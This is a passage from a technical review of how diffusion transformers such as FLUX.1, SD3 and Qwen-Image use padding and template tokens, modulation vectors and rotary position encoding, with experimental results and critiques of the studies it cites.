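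Context from the encoder can also make the model misread a prompt. For "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", FLUX.1 draws a zebra crossing. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts that cause this kind of error, encoded the misread phrase (here, "standing zebra") on its own, and put the resulting tokens back into the full prompt. This reduced misreadings by FLUX.1 [schnell] from 94 to 14 percent.

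### Two tests of padding tokens

Language models normally mask padding tokens so that other tokens can't attend to them. Image generators often leave padding unmasked. Toker and colleagues looked for prompt information in padding tokens at the encoder's output and inside the image network.

For the first test they encoded the prompt with its padding and, separately, a sequence that consisted only of padding. The tokens from the second sequence, which they call clean pads, cannot contain anything about the prompt. They then built two mixtures,

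$$[\text{prompt tokens},\ \text{clean pads}] \qquad\text{and}\qquad [\text{clean pads},\ \text{padding from the prompt}],$$

and generated images from each, using 500 prompts and 10 random seeds. If the encoder had stored part of the prompt in the padding, the second mixture should still produce a related picture.

In Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, SD3 and FLUX.1, the padding carried little or no information about the prompt. Images from the prompt tokens alone matched the prompt as well as ordinary images did, and images from the padding alone matched it hardly better than images from clean pads. The padding did carry prompt information in two models whose text encoders were trained together with the image generator. These were LDM, which uses a BERT encoder, and LLaMA-UNet, which uses a LLaMA language model adapted through LoRA. In LLaMA-UNet, images from the padding alone were closer to the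 ordinary images than those from the prompt tokens alone, with a KID (a measure of the distance between two sets of images) of 0.48 for the padding and 7.37 for the prompt tokens. Most of the information was in the first fifth of the padding. When Toker and colleagues reduced the strength of the LoRA, fewer padding tokens carried content, which is good evidence that the joint training caused the effect.

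The second test repeats the swap during generation. Toker and colleagues ran the model twice in parallel, once with the prompt and once with only padding. Before every attention block at every timestep, they replaced either the prompt tokens or the padding tokens in the first run with the clean padding tokens from the same point in the second run. If a padding token had no prompt information when it left the text encoder, any it contains here must have come from inside the diffusion model.

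In FLUX.1 [schnell] they did pick some up:

| Text tokens kept from the prompt's run | Match with the prompt | Similarity to the ordinary image |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Prompt tokens only | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding only | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| None (clean pads throughout) | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The padding mostly affected the style of the image. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", padding alone produced an image with a cosy style but not the scene described. Images generated from the prompt tokens alone scored as high on matching the prompt as those generated from the full set of tokens, so FLUX.1 does not need information in the padding to draw what the prompt describes. Toker and colleagues concluded that SD3 also uses its padding during generation, though their measurements for this test are from FLUX.1.

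| Models | Text encoder | Attention to text | Padding at the encoder's output | Padding during generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL | Frozen | Cross-attention | Ignored | Cannot change |
| LDM, LLaMA-UNet | Trained with the generator | Cross-attention | Contains prompt information | Cannot change |
| SD3, FLUX.1 | Frozen | Joint attention | Ignored | Gains information |

Another intervention removes the padding entirely. Without padding, FLUX.1 drew vague animals or a cross between a giraffe and a horse for the prompt "a boy visiting a zoo", while SDXL's images changed little. These are single examples, and they do not show that the model needed information stored in the padding, because removing hundreds of tokens also changes every softmax and makes the sequence much shorter than usual.

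### How much attention template tokens get

Qwen-Image wraps each prompt in a chat template with a system message that asks for a description of the image. After encoding, it discards everything before the prompt and keeps five tokens after the prompt: an end-of-message marker, a line break, a start-of-message marker, the word "assistant" and another line break. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, a July 2026 study from Nanjing University and Alibaba, measured how much of the I2T attention these tokens receive.

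| Model and prompts | Prompt tokens (average) | Template tokens | Template's share of I2T attention | One template token against one prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, "An apple" | 2 | 5 | 92% | 4.6 times |
| Qwen-Image, GenEval | 7.9 | 5 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| Qwen-Image, long English prompts | 82.1 | 5 | 29% | 7.2 times |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese prompts | 60.5 | 5 | 36% | 6.2 times |
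| FLUX.2, GenEval | 8.1 | 33 | 92% | 3.3 times |
| Krea-2-Turbo, GenEval | 7.9 | 5 | 67% | 3.1 times |

For the prompt "An apple", the end-of-message marker alone received more than 13 percent of all attention from image tokens at the highest noise level, over six times as much as the word "apple". Template tokens thus act as attention sinks. Their combined share falls as prompts get longer, but each template token's advantage over a prompt token does not shrink.

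Since the five template tokens come after the prompt, the encoder could have stored a summary of it in them. Two swaps at the encoder's output suggest that they hold very little information at this stage, usually too little to matter. In the first, Qwen-Image received the prompt tokens of one prompt and the template tokens of another, and it drew what the first prompt described. The second replaced the template tokens of 40 prompts with an average over 100 other prompts. The median similarity to the original image was 0.99, and the mean was 0.93. A few pictures changed completely, often into a portrait of a person, which is also what the model draws from an empty prompt. Stronger classifier-free guidance mostly restored the right object.

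### Following an apple through the network

To see what happens inside the network, the team ran a distilled two-step version of Qwen-Image for a single step. They generated one image from "An apple" and one from "A banana", then copied queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run for more and more of the 1,440 attention heads in the model's 60 blocks.

The order in which they copied the heads made a large difference. When they started with the heads in which image tokens attend most to the prompt, the apple did not become a banana, and the picture drifted towards the default portrait. When they started with the heads in which image tokens attend least to the prompt, copying about 18 percent of the heads was enough to produce a banana. The heads that determined the object were mostly in the first ten and last ten blocks. Copying only the early heads switched the fruit cleanly,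 and copying only the late ones switched it with some distortion. Copying only the heads in the forty blocks between had almost no effect.

This shows that heads can determine the object without attending to much of the prompt, but it does not show that the template tokens are responsible, because copying a head also copies what it computes for image tokens. A further experiment copied the queries, keys and values of one group of text tokens at a time. Copying them for the template tokens changed the picture drastically with only a fraction of the blocks included, while copying them for the prompt tokens did little until nearly all blocks were included. A banana did not appear in either case. The template tokens are clearly necessary for a normal image, but they do not store enough information by themselves to specify which fruit it shows. The team concludes that the image tokens in particular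 carry part of that information.

The most interesting result is the order in which information moves. Starting from the first block and adding one block at a time, the team stopped the template tokens from attending either to the prompt or to the image:

- Without access to the prompt, the template tokens still supported a recognisable apple.
- Without access to the image in the first block only, little changed.
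- Without access to the image in the first two blocks, the apple was gone.

The proposed explanation is that image tokens take in information from the prompt in the first block, when they are still pure noise. In the second block, the template tokens get the object's identity from the image tokens, and in later blocks the image tokens draw on the template tokens.

However, the two masks differ greatly in size. For "An apple", hiding the prompt removes two tokens from view, whereas hiding the image leaves a template token with only seven tokens to attend to. Some of the damage could come from having so few tokens available, but an equally severe mask in the first block does no harm, which is evidence against this explanation. The first step of the sequence, from prompt to image, is inferred from these results. Preventing image tokens from attending to the prompt after the first block would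 test it directly.

Pruning comes close to such a test. The team switched off 288 of the full model's 1,440 heads during the last 80 percent of the steps. Removing the heads that attend most to the prompt lowered the GenEval score only from 76.1 to 75.5. Removing those that attend most to the template tokens lowered it to 69.6, and removing random heads lowered it to 51.3. So after the first steps, Qwen-Image can do without many of the heads that attend most to the prompt. The heads that attend most to the template tokens matter more, and other heads, including those that fit the parts of the picture together, matter more still.

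### Other encoders, and why an empty token can matter

The attention pattern also appears in models with encoders other than Qwen-Image's: FLUX.2, which uses Mistral-3, and Krea-2-Turbo, which uses Qwen3-VL and has only single-stream blocks. Copying heads had a similar effect in both models. The layer-mask results, which support the claim about the order, come from Qwen-Image alone. In SD3 and FLUX.1, which have no chat template, the prompt tokens seem to stay important for longer, since adding early prompt features back into later layers improved the images.

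FLUX.2 also provides the clearest example of a token that carries no information about the prompt. It keeps the whole system message before the prompt, and the most attended text token is often the word "that" in this message. In Mistral-3, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the prompt can't affect this token, and Mistral-3 gives it the same vector for every image.

Such a token can still become useful because the encoder sets only the starting value of its residual stream. That value determines the token's first query and key, which in turn determine what the token collects and which other tokens attend to it. In joint attention, an empty token can take in information from the image in one block and pass it on in the next, whereas in a U-Net it stays empty.

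The study does not explain why training settles on these tokens in particular. One plausible reason is that they are predictable. A prompt's words vary in number, order and meaning, while a template token is always present with nearly the same vector, so later blocks can learn to find it by a fixed key. The growth of attention with depth fits this idea. In Qwen-Image, the template tokens receive almost no attention in the first block. Attention to them reaches half its later level around block 11 and peaks around block 20, and the depth at which it starts to rise hardly depends on the prompt.

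## Modulation: how timestep and prompt summary steer every block

Besides the text and image tokens, each block of a diffusion transformer receives a single conditioning vector, which it uses to rescale the activations of every token. This vector depends on the timestep. In SD3 and FLUX.1, it also depends on the pooled embedding, a one-vector summary of the prompt. Qwen-Image and several other recent models have dropped this summary, and researchers disagree about whether it was useful.

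### From one vector to scale, shift and gate

Budny, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers*, write the conditioning vector of SD3.5 as a sum:

$$y = \text{MLP}_t(t) + \text{MLP}_p(p)$$

Here $t$ is the timestep, which the model represents as a set of sine and cosine values, and $p$ is the pooled embedding. According to *FluxSpace* (Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag, 2024), FLUX.1 [dev] adds a third term for the guidance strength, a user setting for how closely the image should follow the prompt.

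Each block has linear layers that turn $y$ into vectors with one number per channel. Attention uses three of these vectors:

$$\gamma = W_\gamma\, y + b_\gamma,\qquad \beta = W_\beta\, y + b_\beta,\qquad g = W_g\, y + b_g$$

(The models first pass $y$ through a simple nonlinear function, which these formulas leave out.) The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ change what goes into attention, and the gate $g$ sets how much of the result enters the residual stream. For a token $x$ whose channels have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

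$$\text{AdaLN}(x) = (1+\gamma)\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,\qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + g\odot \text{Attention}(\text{AdaLN}(x)),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. The block's MLP has a scale, a shift and a gate of its own and works the same way.

Take a channel with the value 3 in a token whose mean is 1 and whose standard deviation is 2. Normalisation turns the 3 into $(3-1)/2 = 1$. To keep the comparison simple, suppose that attention always returns 0.8 in this channel:

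| Situation | Scale | Shift | Value entering attention | Gate | Amount added | Channel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One timestep | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Another timestep | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The same attention weights can therefore have a small effect at one noise level and a large one at another. Because a scale multiplies the same channel in every token, modulation is also linked to massive activations, which a later section covers.

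Modulation is less targeted than attention. In a double-stream block, text and image tokens have separate projections, but all image tokens receive the same scale, shift and gate, whether they show the sky or a face. These three vectors also do not depend on the image. Budny and colleagues point out that two pictures with the same prompt and timestep get identical modulation, even if one has already lost an object. They propose adding a small network that uses the latent to correct the modulation at each step.

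The modulation projections hold about a third of the weights in each MM-DiT block. A block of width $d$ has twelve $d \times d$ modulation matrices, six per stream, out of about $36d^2$ weights in total. Chen and colleagues had all 18 blocks of such a model share one set of these matrices, which cut the parameter count from 902 million to 631 million. The scores changed by no more than the margin of error, so most of the separate projections were unnecessary.

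### Why the gates start at zero

The "Zero" in AdaLN-Zero means that the layers that produce the gates start training with all their weights at zero, so $g=0$ and every block initially returns its input unchanged. Otherwise, dozens of untrained attention and MLP layers would add random values to the residual stream.

A closed gate does not stop the block from learning. Write $F$ for the attention output of a token and $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's new value. Then this token contributes

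$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \delta\odot F,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial F} = \delta\odot g.$$

When $g=0$, the second gradient vanishes but the first generally does not. The gates therefore change first, and the attention weights start to update once the gates are nonzero.

This version beat cross-attention and in-context conditioning (extra tokens) in Peebles and Xie's comparison. The result applies to timesteps and class labels, not to whole sentences. MM-DiT in effect returned to in-context conditioning for the prompt but kept modulation for the timestep and the prompt summary.

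### A few very large entries

*A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the conditioning vectors of six models that generate ImageNet pictures from a class label. Each vector has 1,152 entries and is the sum of a class embedding and a timestep embedding. In most of the models, only 10 to 20 entries are large, typically 5 to 8, and the rest lie between about 0.001 and 0.1.

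To count the entries that matter, they used the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |y_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}$$

If $k$ entries have the same size and the others are zero, the ratio is $k$. In REPA, one of the six models, the ratio was 17.7, or 1.5 percent of the 1,152 entries. The share was between 1.6 and 2.3 percent in four others and 10.5 percent in the original DiT. The sparsity develops during training. In a smaller REPA model, the share fell from about 90 percent to under 6 percent over 200,000 steps.

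Pham and colleagues then set some of REPA's entries to zero at every sampling step and generated 5,000 images for each setting. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, and the Inception Score is higher when images are recognisable and varied.

| Entries set to zero | Number removed | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.2 | 176 |
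| Smaller than 0.01 | 448 | 7.2 | 172 |
| Smaller than 0.02 | 762 | 9.2 | 125 |
| Smaller than 0.05 | 1,110 | 56.2 | 20 |
| Larger than 5 | 2 | 7.8 | 164 |
| Larger than 1 | 8 | 523.8 | 2 |

The large entries dominate because the projections are linear. The scale, for example, is a weighted sum of the columns $w_i$ of its matrix:

$$W_\gamma\, y = \sum_i y_i\, w_i$$

If the columns have similar lengths, an entry of 6 contributes 300 times as much as an entry of 0.02. Training could have compensated by giving the small entries longer columns, but the first pruning result indicates that it did not for the smallest 448 entries.

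The paper's claim that quality survives the loss of two-thirds of the vector is too generous. Removing 39 percent of the entries has almost no effect, but removing 66 percent lowers the Inception Score by more than a quarter. Keeping only the 42 largest entries produces poor images, even though 42 is more than twice the participation ratio, so the small entries clearly matter in combination. The paper also reports that pruning sometimes improves the images, but the largest gain in FID, for the LightningDiT model, is about 0.07, which is too small to mean much with 5,000 images.

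It is also unclear how far the bottleneck is "semantic". The vectors for different classes had cosine similarities of 0.90–0.99, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. But when Pham and colleagues left out the timestep embedding, the similarity fell to 0.52–0.85, and the participation ratio rose to 36–70 percent of the entries. A large term shared by all classes can produce this pattern. Suppose two class vectors of length 1 are at right angles to each other and to a timestep vector of length 10. Adding the timestep vector to both raises their similarity from 0 to $100/101 = 0.99$ without changing the difference between them.

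The large entries contain some class information, and they vary most from class to class. But removing them probably also removes information about the noise level, and that loss alone could ruin the images.

SD3 does not have the same bottleneck. Its participation ratio is 55 percent of the entries in the 2-billion-parameter model and 27 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model. Its vectors for different prompts are still more than 99 percent similar. The timestep does not explain this, because the prompt's part alone has a similarity of about 0.99 across prompts.

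### Removing the prompt summary

If the conditioning vector barely changes with the prompt, the pooled embedding may not be worth keeping. Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, tested this by setting the embedding to zero. They used 1,000 short prompts of 10 tokens and 1,000 long ones of 77, and compared FLUX.1 [schnell] with HiDream-Fast, an image model whose text encoders include the language model Llama. The scores come from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences:

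| Model and prompts | Nothing removed | Pooled embedding removed | T5 or Llama removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell], short | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell], long | 10.3 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| HiDream-Fast, short | 7.9 | 8.1 | −21.5 |
| HiDream-Fast, long | 12.8 | 13.0 | −20.8 |

FLUX.1 [schnell] uses the pooled embedding for short prompts but hardly at all for long ones, and HiDream-Fast does not seem to use it for either. In the last column, HiDream-Fast collapses without Llama, while FLUX.1 [schnell] without T5 still matches short prompts about as well by CLIP score (28.9) as it does without the pooled embedding (29.0). The CLIP score may overstate the effect of a signal that comes from CLIP, and ImageReward does show a clear loss, but the pooled embedding can evidently convey much of a short prompt by itself.

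FLUX Kontext, the editing version of FLUX.1, gave the clearest null result. A vision-language model rated from 0 to 100 how fully each edit had been carried out:

| Version of FLUX Kontext | Material | Object | Style | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 78 | 68 | 71 |
| Pooled embedding removed | 69 | 78 | 68 | 71 |
| Pooled path strengthened | 79 | 81 | 72 | 78 |

Starodubcev and colleagues suspected that CLIP has trouble with instructions such as "replace the car" because it was trained on captions. But when they gave CLIP a description of the finished picture instead, scores rose 3 points for materials and fell 3 points for objects.

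### Steering through the same path

The last row of the table comes from modulation guidance, which needs no training. It adds to the conditioning vector the difference between the vectors for a positive prompt $p_+$ and a negative prompt $p_-$:

$$\hat{y} = y(p,t) + w\,\big(y(p_+,t) - y(p_-,t)\big)$$

For FLUX Kontext, the positive prompt described the finished picture and the negative prompt was blank. The strength $w$ was 3, and the first five blocks kept their normal modulation. The gains for materials and replacements exceeded the stated margins of error (4 to 5 points), but the gain for style did not. The edited pictures stayed about as faithful to the originals as before.

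The method also works for ordinary generation. With a positive prompt of "Ultra-detailed, photorealistic, cinematic" and a negative prompt of "Low-res, flat, cartoonish", human raters preferred the look of the guided image in 72 percent of comparisons for FLUX.1 [schnell] and 56 percent for [dev]. For [dev], though, they judged the guided image the better match to the prompt in only 44 percent of comparisons. Modulation can also affect attention, because it changes the activations used to compute the queries and keys. When Starodubcev and colleagues steered towards "Natural and realistic hands", attention to the words for hands increased.

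Two earlier methods found meaningful directions in the conditioning vector of FLUX.1 [dev]. *TokenVerse* (2025) subtracts the vector for a prompt with "dog" from the vector for the same prompt with "Poodle dog" and adds the difference during generation. This turns the dog into a poodle, but it also changes a cat in the same picture. When the method changes only the modulation of the text token "dog", the effect stays mostly on the dog, because joint attention carries it to the matching part of the image. *TokenVerse* can also learn such a direction from a photograph and its caption to capture a particular person, pose or kind of lighting.

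Dalva and colleagues edit the pooled embedding directly. They take the embedding of an edit, such as "comics style", remove the part that points in the same direction as the original prompt's embedding, and blend the rest into the original. As the share of the edit grows, a portrait of a man gradually turns into a comic drawing. They apply the new modulation only to the text tokens, as *TokenVerse* does in its local version. For detailed changes such as adding a smile, they edit the attention outputs instead, because the pooled embedding mostly affects style and overall appearance. The evidence for these directions is mostly example images.

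### Why a weak signal can still steer

Redundancy explains much of the apparent conflict. When researchers remove the pooled embedding, the text tokens still contain the whole prompt, so the image may not change even if the model can use the embedding. Steering adds information that the text tokens lack, such as "cinematic" or a different breed of dog.

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. They replaced the layer through which text tokens enter the network with a version that blocks chosen styles or objects. In SD3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev], they found they also had to replace the MLP that processes the pooled embedding, presumably because it could still supply a concept blocked in the tokens, although they give no figures for this step.

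The most direct evidence that a pooled embedding can help with steering, even if it isn't useful in normal operation, comes from COSMOS, a model without one. Starodubcev and colleagues added a pooled embedding by training a small MLP while keeping the rest of the network frozen. During training, they gave the text-token path an empty prompt, so that prompt information could only come through the MLP. With the normal prompt restored, the MLP brought no improvement, and raters found the images slightly less complex. With modulation guidance, however, the new version won 60 percent of comparisons with the original on aesthetics and 70 percent on complexity.

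The size of the signal probably matters too. In SD3, if the prompt parts of two conditioning vectors are equally long and have a similarity of 0.995, they differ by about $\sqrt{2(1-0.995)} = 0.1$ of their length. Guidance with $w=3$ adds three times the difference between two opposed prompts, so it can move the vector much further than a change of prompt normally would. None of these studies measured the corresponding distances in FLUX.1. A comparison with random shifts of equal length would also help, since any large shift could produce part of the gain in detail, though a random one is unlikely to cause a specific change such as turning a dog into a poodle.

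## Position encoding: when attention follows place and when it follows content

Modulation treats all image tokens alike, and attention sums over tokens without regard to their order, so neither indicates where in the picture a token belongs. Without position encoding, shuffling the image tokens would just shuffle the output in the same way. SD3 adds a position vector to each image token at the input, while FLUX and Qwen-Image use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys in every block. With RoPE, the attention score between two tokens depends on their content and how far apart they are.

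### One rotated pair

RoPE groups the channels of each query and key into pairs and treats a pair as an arrow in a plane. It turns the arrow by an angle that grows with the token's position: $m\theta$ for a query at position $m$ and $n\theta$ for a key at position $n$. With $R$ for a rotation, the pair adds this amount to the attention score:

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)^\top(R_{n\theta}\,k)=q^\top R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k=\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\big(\alpha+(n-m)\theta\big)$$

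$\alpha$ is the angle from $q$ to $k$ before the rotation, and the positions appear only as the difference $n-m$. For example, if $\theta=30°$ and two arrows of length 1 point the same way, RoPE turns them by 300° and 360° at positions 10 and 12. This leaves them 60° apart, so they contribute $\cos 60°=0.5$. At positions 40 and 42, RoPE turns them by 1,200° and 1,260°, which again leaves them 60° apart, so the contribution is the same.

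Under this formula, a head can also combine place and content. If the key's arrow starts 60° behind the query's, the contribution is largest when the key is two positions past the query. A head can therefore learn to favour a certain kind of content two columns to the right.

For images, RoPE turns some pairs by the token's row and others by its column. Greenberg describes three indices per token in FLUX.1, $(t,h,w)$, of which $h$ and $w$ are the row and column. Video models use $t$ for time. In FLUX.1 the channels assigned to $t$ stay unrotated, according to Mikaeili, Patashnik and colleagues (2026), in *Untwisting RoPE*, so they compare content only. The score, before division by $\sqrt d$, is the sum over all pairs:

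$$s=\sum_{\text{row pairs}}\|q_j\|\|k_j\|\cos(\alpha_j+\Delta h\,\theta_j)+\sum_{\text{column pairs}}\|q_j\|\|k_j\|\cos(\alpha_j+\Delta w\,\theta_j)+\sum_{\text{unrotated}}\|q_j\|\|k_j\|\cos\alpha_j$$

### Fast and slow channels

Each pair has its own speed $\theta_j$. Dulani (2026), in *Latent Fusion*, works out the speeds for the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein, where 32 of each head's 128 channels encode the row and another 32 the column. That makes 16 pairs per direction, with

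$$\theta_j=2000^{-j/16},\qquad \text{tokens per full turn}=\frac{2\pi}{\theta_j}.$$

A 1024 by 1024 image is 64 tokens wide, so the two ends of a row are 63 positions apart:

| Pair $j$ | Tokens per full turn | Rotation between neighbours | Rotation across the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 57° | 10 turns |
| 4 | 42 | 8.6° | 1.5 turns |
| 8 | 281 | 1.3° | 81° |
| 12 | 1,879 | 0.2° | 12° |
| 15 | 7,814 | 0.05° | 3° |

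Pair 0 separates immediate neighbours well, but it gives the same angle for a token 1 position away as for one 7.3 positions away. Pair 15's angle hardly changes across the picture, so its contribution depends almost entirely on content. A head will therefore attend by place if most of its query and key length is in fast pairs, and by content if most of it is in slow pairs.

Mikaeili and colleagues checked this in FLUX.1 [dev] by zeroing either the fast or the slow channels and averaging the attention maps of the single-stream blocks at four sampling steps. With only the slow channels left, a query attended to similar-looking regions across the picture, while the fast channels kept attention on nearby positions. The evidence is a set of example maps, but they agree with the arithmetic.

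### Added once, or rotated in every block

In SD3, a token at position $m$ enters the first block as $x_m+p_m$, its content plus a position vector. If we ignore normalisation and modulation and write $W$ for the combined query and key matrices, the first block's score is

$$(x_m+p_m)^\top W(x_n+p_n)=x_m^\top Wx_n+x_m^\top Wp_n+p_m^\top Wx_n+p_m^\top Wp_n.$$

Content and position can therefore influence attention separately or together. The position vector also becomes part of the residual stream, so it enters the values, and later blocks can preserve or overwrite it. RoPE does not change the values, and it supplies exact positions again in every block. Dulani notes that the fixed size of SD3.5-medium's table of position vectors limits the grids it can handle, whereas rotations extend to any grid.

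The best evidence on what this difference does inside a network comes from image classifiers and encoders. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi et al., 2026) compares four networks of each kind, all with 12 blocks. In those that add positions once, about 20 internal features held most of the spatial structure. After the researchers removed these features at block 2, no later block restored that structure. In the RoPE networks, they switched off the rotations in the first six blocks and left them on in the last six. By the final block, the networks had rebuilt 50 to 71 percent of the lost structure. The same contrast probably holds between SD3 and FLUX.1, but nobody has run this test on the generators.

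FLUX.1 gives all text tokens position zero, so RoPE leaves their queries and keys unchanged. Two text tokens are always at distance zero from each other, so any information about word order has to come from T5. The offset between a text token and an image token equals the image token's row and column, so the network could use text tokens as a fixed reference point for working out absolute positions. Classifiers have no text and seem to use the picture's border instead. Mannes and colleagues could read the row or column of border patches from the RoPE networks with 95 to 100 percent accuracy, but that of interior patches with only 14 to 56 percent accuracy.

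### Changing positions in one block at a time

To find out which blocks of FLUX.1 [dev] attend by place and which by content, Wei and colleagues generated images from 50 ChatGPT-written prompts, using five seeds for each. They then regenerated all 250 images with the same prompts and seeds, changing RoPE in just one of the 57 blocks. They kept the rotation of the image queries and either removed the rotation of the image keys or shifted the keys' positions. For example, a shift of 10 rows and 10 columns changes key positions 0–63 to 10–73 along each axis.

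They compared each result with the original by PSNR, which is higher when the pixels are more alike:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared pixel difference}}$$

The researchers took a low average PSNR as a sign that a block depends on position, and a high one as a sign that it depends on the similarity of queries and keys. Block 2 had the lowest score. Removing its key rotations severely damaged the image, and shifting them produced stripes. Block 0 had the highest score, and its images were nearly identical to the originals.

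Position dependence showed no simple trend with depth. For their editing experiments, Wei and colleagues selected blocks 1, 2, 4, 26, 30, 54 and 55 as the most position-dependent, and blocks 0, 7, 8, 9, 10, 18, 25, 28, 37, 42, 45, 50 and 56 as more content-dependent. Both lists include double-stream and single-stream blocks, and some adjacent blocks, such as 25 and 26, are on opposite lists.

### Problems with the inference

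A high PSNR may mean that the block attends by content, or that its attention has little effect on the image. Either could be true of block 0. A low PSNR is also ambiguous, because the block may specialise in position or may be one of the vital blocks, whose removal changes the image strongly. Repeating the experiment with a disturbance of similar size but unrelated to position would help separate these explanations.

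Removing the keys' rotation also does more than take position away. The queries are still rotated, so a pair contributes

$$\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos(\alpha-m\theta),$$

as if every key were in the top left corner. For a query far from that corner, the fast pairs now rotate the content comparison by a large and essentially arbitrary angle. The test therefore disturbs matching by content as well as by place. Comparing content alone would require removing the rotation from queries and keys together.

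Shifting the keys has a different problem, because it changes relative positions as well as absolute ones. In training, every image token's own key is at distance zero. After a shift of 20 columns, its own key is 20 columns away, and the key at distance zero belongs to a token 20 columns to the left. The leftmost 20 of the 64 columns have no key at distance zero. A block that uses only relative positions would also fail in that strip, so the stripes do not show that block 2 uses absolute positions. Wei and colleagues suggest that it does, and that the stripes appear because a query at (0,0) no longer has a key at (0,0).

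One-block tests can also understate how much the network depends on position encoding, because the other 56 blocks still have it. If FLUX.1 can rebuild spatial structure as the classifiers did, a block might depend heavily on position and still get a high score. Completely turning off RoPE ruined the images in Dulani's editor, which is based on FLUX.2 Klein.

### Three editing recipes

Wei and colleagues used their block lists to edit pictures, which gives a partial test of the lists. Each recipe generates the source picture and the edited one in parallel from the same noise and passes information from the first to the second:

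- **Adding an object.** Most of the picture should stay where it is, so the image tokens of the edited picture use the source's keys and values in the seven position-dependent blocks.
- **Changing a pose**, such as making a standing dog jump. The dog's fur has to move with its body, so the exchange takes place in the 13 content-dependent blocks.
- **Replacing a background.** The edited picture keeps its own keys but receives the source's values in the foreground region, in all 57 blocks and until step 45 of 50.

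The source image's keys and values tend to suppress new objects. To add one, the method runs the first few denoising steps, uses the attention to the new object's word to find where the object is forming, then restarts with that region excluded from the exchange.

Wei and colleagues then swapped the block lists. In the table, the first score is the CLIP similarity between the source and edited pictures, and the second measures how well the change in the picture matches the change in the text.

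| Edit | Blocks that use the source's keys and values | Similarity to source | Match with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an object | 7 position-dependent | 0.974 | 0.202 |
| Adding an object | 13 content-dependent | 0.926 | 0.198 |
| Adding an object | All 57 | 0.969 | 0.202 |
| Changing a pose | 13 content-dependent | 0.940 | 0.153 |
| Changing a pose | 7 position-dependent | 0.992 | 0.057 |
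| Changing a pose | All 57 | 0.996 | 0.008 |

For changes of pose, feeding the source's keys and values into the seven position-dependent blocks copied the source almost exactly, while feeding them into nearly twice as many content-dependent blocks still allowed the dog to jump. Wei and colleagues predicted this, and it shows that the lists are useful. In a survey of 37 people, 74.1 percent of the choices for this task favoured their results over those of four other methods. But the swap doesn't settle whether position dependence explains the copying, because it should also produce a near copy if the seven blocks are simply the most influential ones.

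Background replacement treats all blocks alike, so it doesn't test the difference between them. Wei and colleagues report that it preserves the foreground in both kinds of block. That makes sense if a token's best match by content is often the token at its own position, since attending by place or by content would then give the same result.

### Moving positions in the whole network

Bai, Li and Huang (2025), in *Positional Encoding Field*, rearranged the positions of the noise tokens. The model still produced a recognisable face, but blocks of the picture were displaced to match, with visible seams between them. From this, they conclude that position encoding largely enforces the picture's overall coherence. Their examples show that position strongly controls layout, but the seams show that the network fails to join the displaced patches properly.

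This finding can be used to show a photographed scene from a new angle. Bai and colleagues estimated the scene's 3D shape and gave the photograph's tokens in FLUX.1 Kontext the positions they would have in the new view. This partly worked without any training. The errors arose because each token moves as a whole 16 by 16 pixel patch and several points in space can land on the same position. They then trained a version with a third direction for depth and finer position grids in 20 of the 24 heads, and it beat the methods they compared it with on three datasets.

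Sella, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *LooseRoPE*, show that the same attention operation can shift from place towards content. They start from a picture with an object crudely pasted in and ask FLUX Kontext to blend it. Sometimes the model leaves the pasted region almost untouched, and its attention there is very local. In other cases the object disappears, and attention is spread widely. LooseRoPE multiplies all positions by a factor $r$ between 0 and 1 when output queries in the pasted region attend to the input picture:

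$$\cos\big(\alpha+r\,(n-m)\,\theta\big)$$

With $r=0.25$, a token 8 positions away counts as 2 away. In one example, a duck's head was pasted over a giraffe's, and a query on the duck's neck normally attended to the pasted piece around it. With the smaller distances, it attended to the giraffe's neck. LooseRoPE keeps $r$ near 1 for distinctive parts such as faces, to copy them faithfully. It also rescales attention to the pasted region and can have a vision-language model adjust the settings, so the quality of its final pictures can't be attributed to the RoPE change alone. The attention maps are more direct evidence. They suggest that a block is "position-dependent" or "content-dependent" under given conditions, and that the balance can change without any change to its weights.

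This kind of attention still needs some positional information. When Mikaeili and colleagues let a new image attend to a reference picture to transfer its style, FLUX.1 also copied the reference's content. Removing RoPE from that attention produced broken images. Weakening the fast channels of the reference's keys and strengthening the slow ones transferred the style without copying the content. Weakening only the slow channels did not help.

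### Pictures larger than the training size

Pictures larger than the training images contain distances that did not occur in training, and FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image tend to repeat objects and blur details at these sizes. In *UltraImage*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) slowed one pair at a time to find the cause. Slowing a fast pair blurred textures but kept the layout. Slowing the pair whose full turn is about as long as the training image removed the repetition, and slowing the slowest pairs changed almost nothing.

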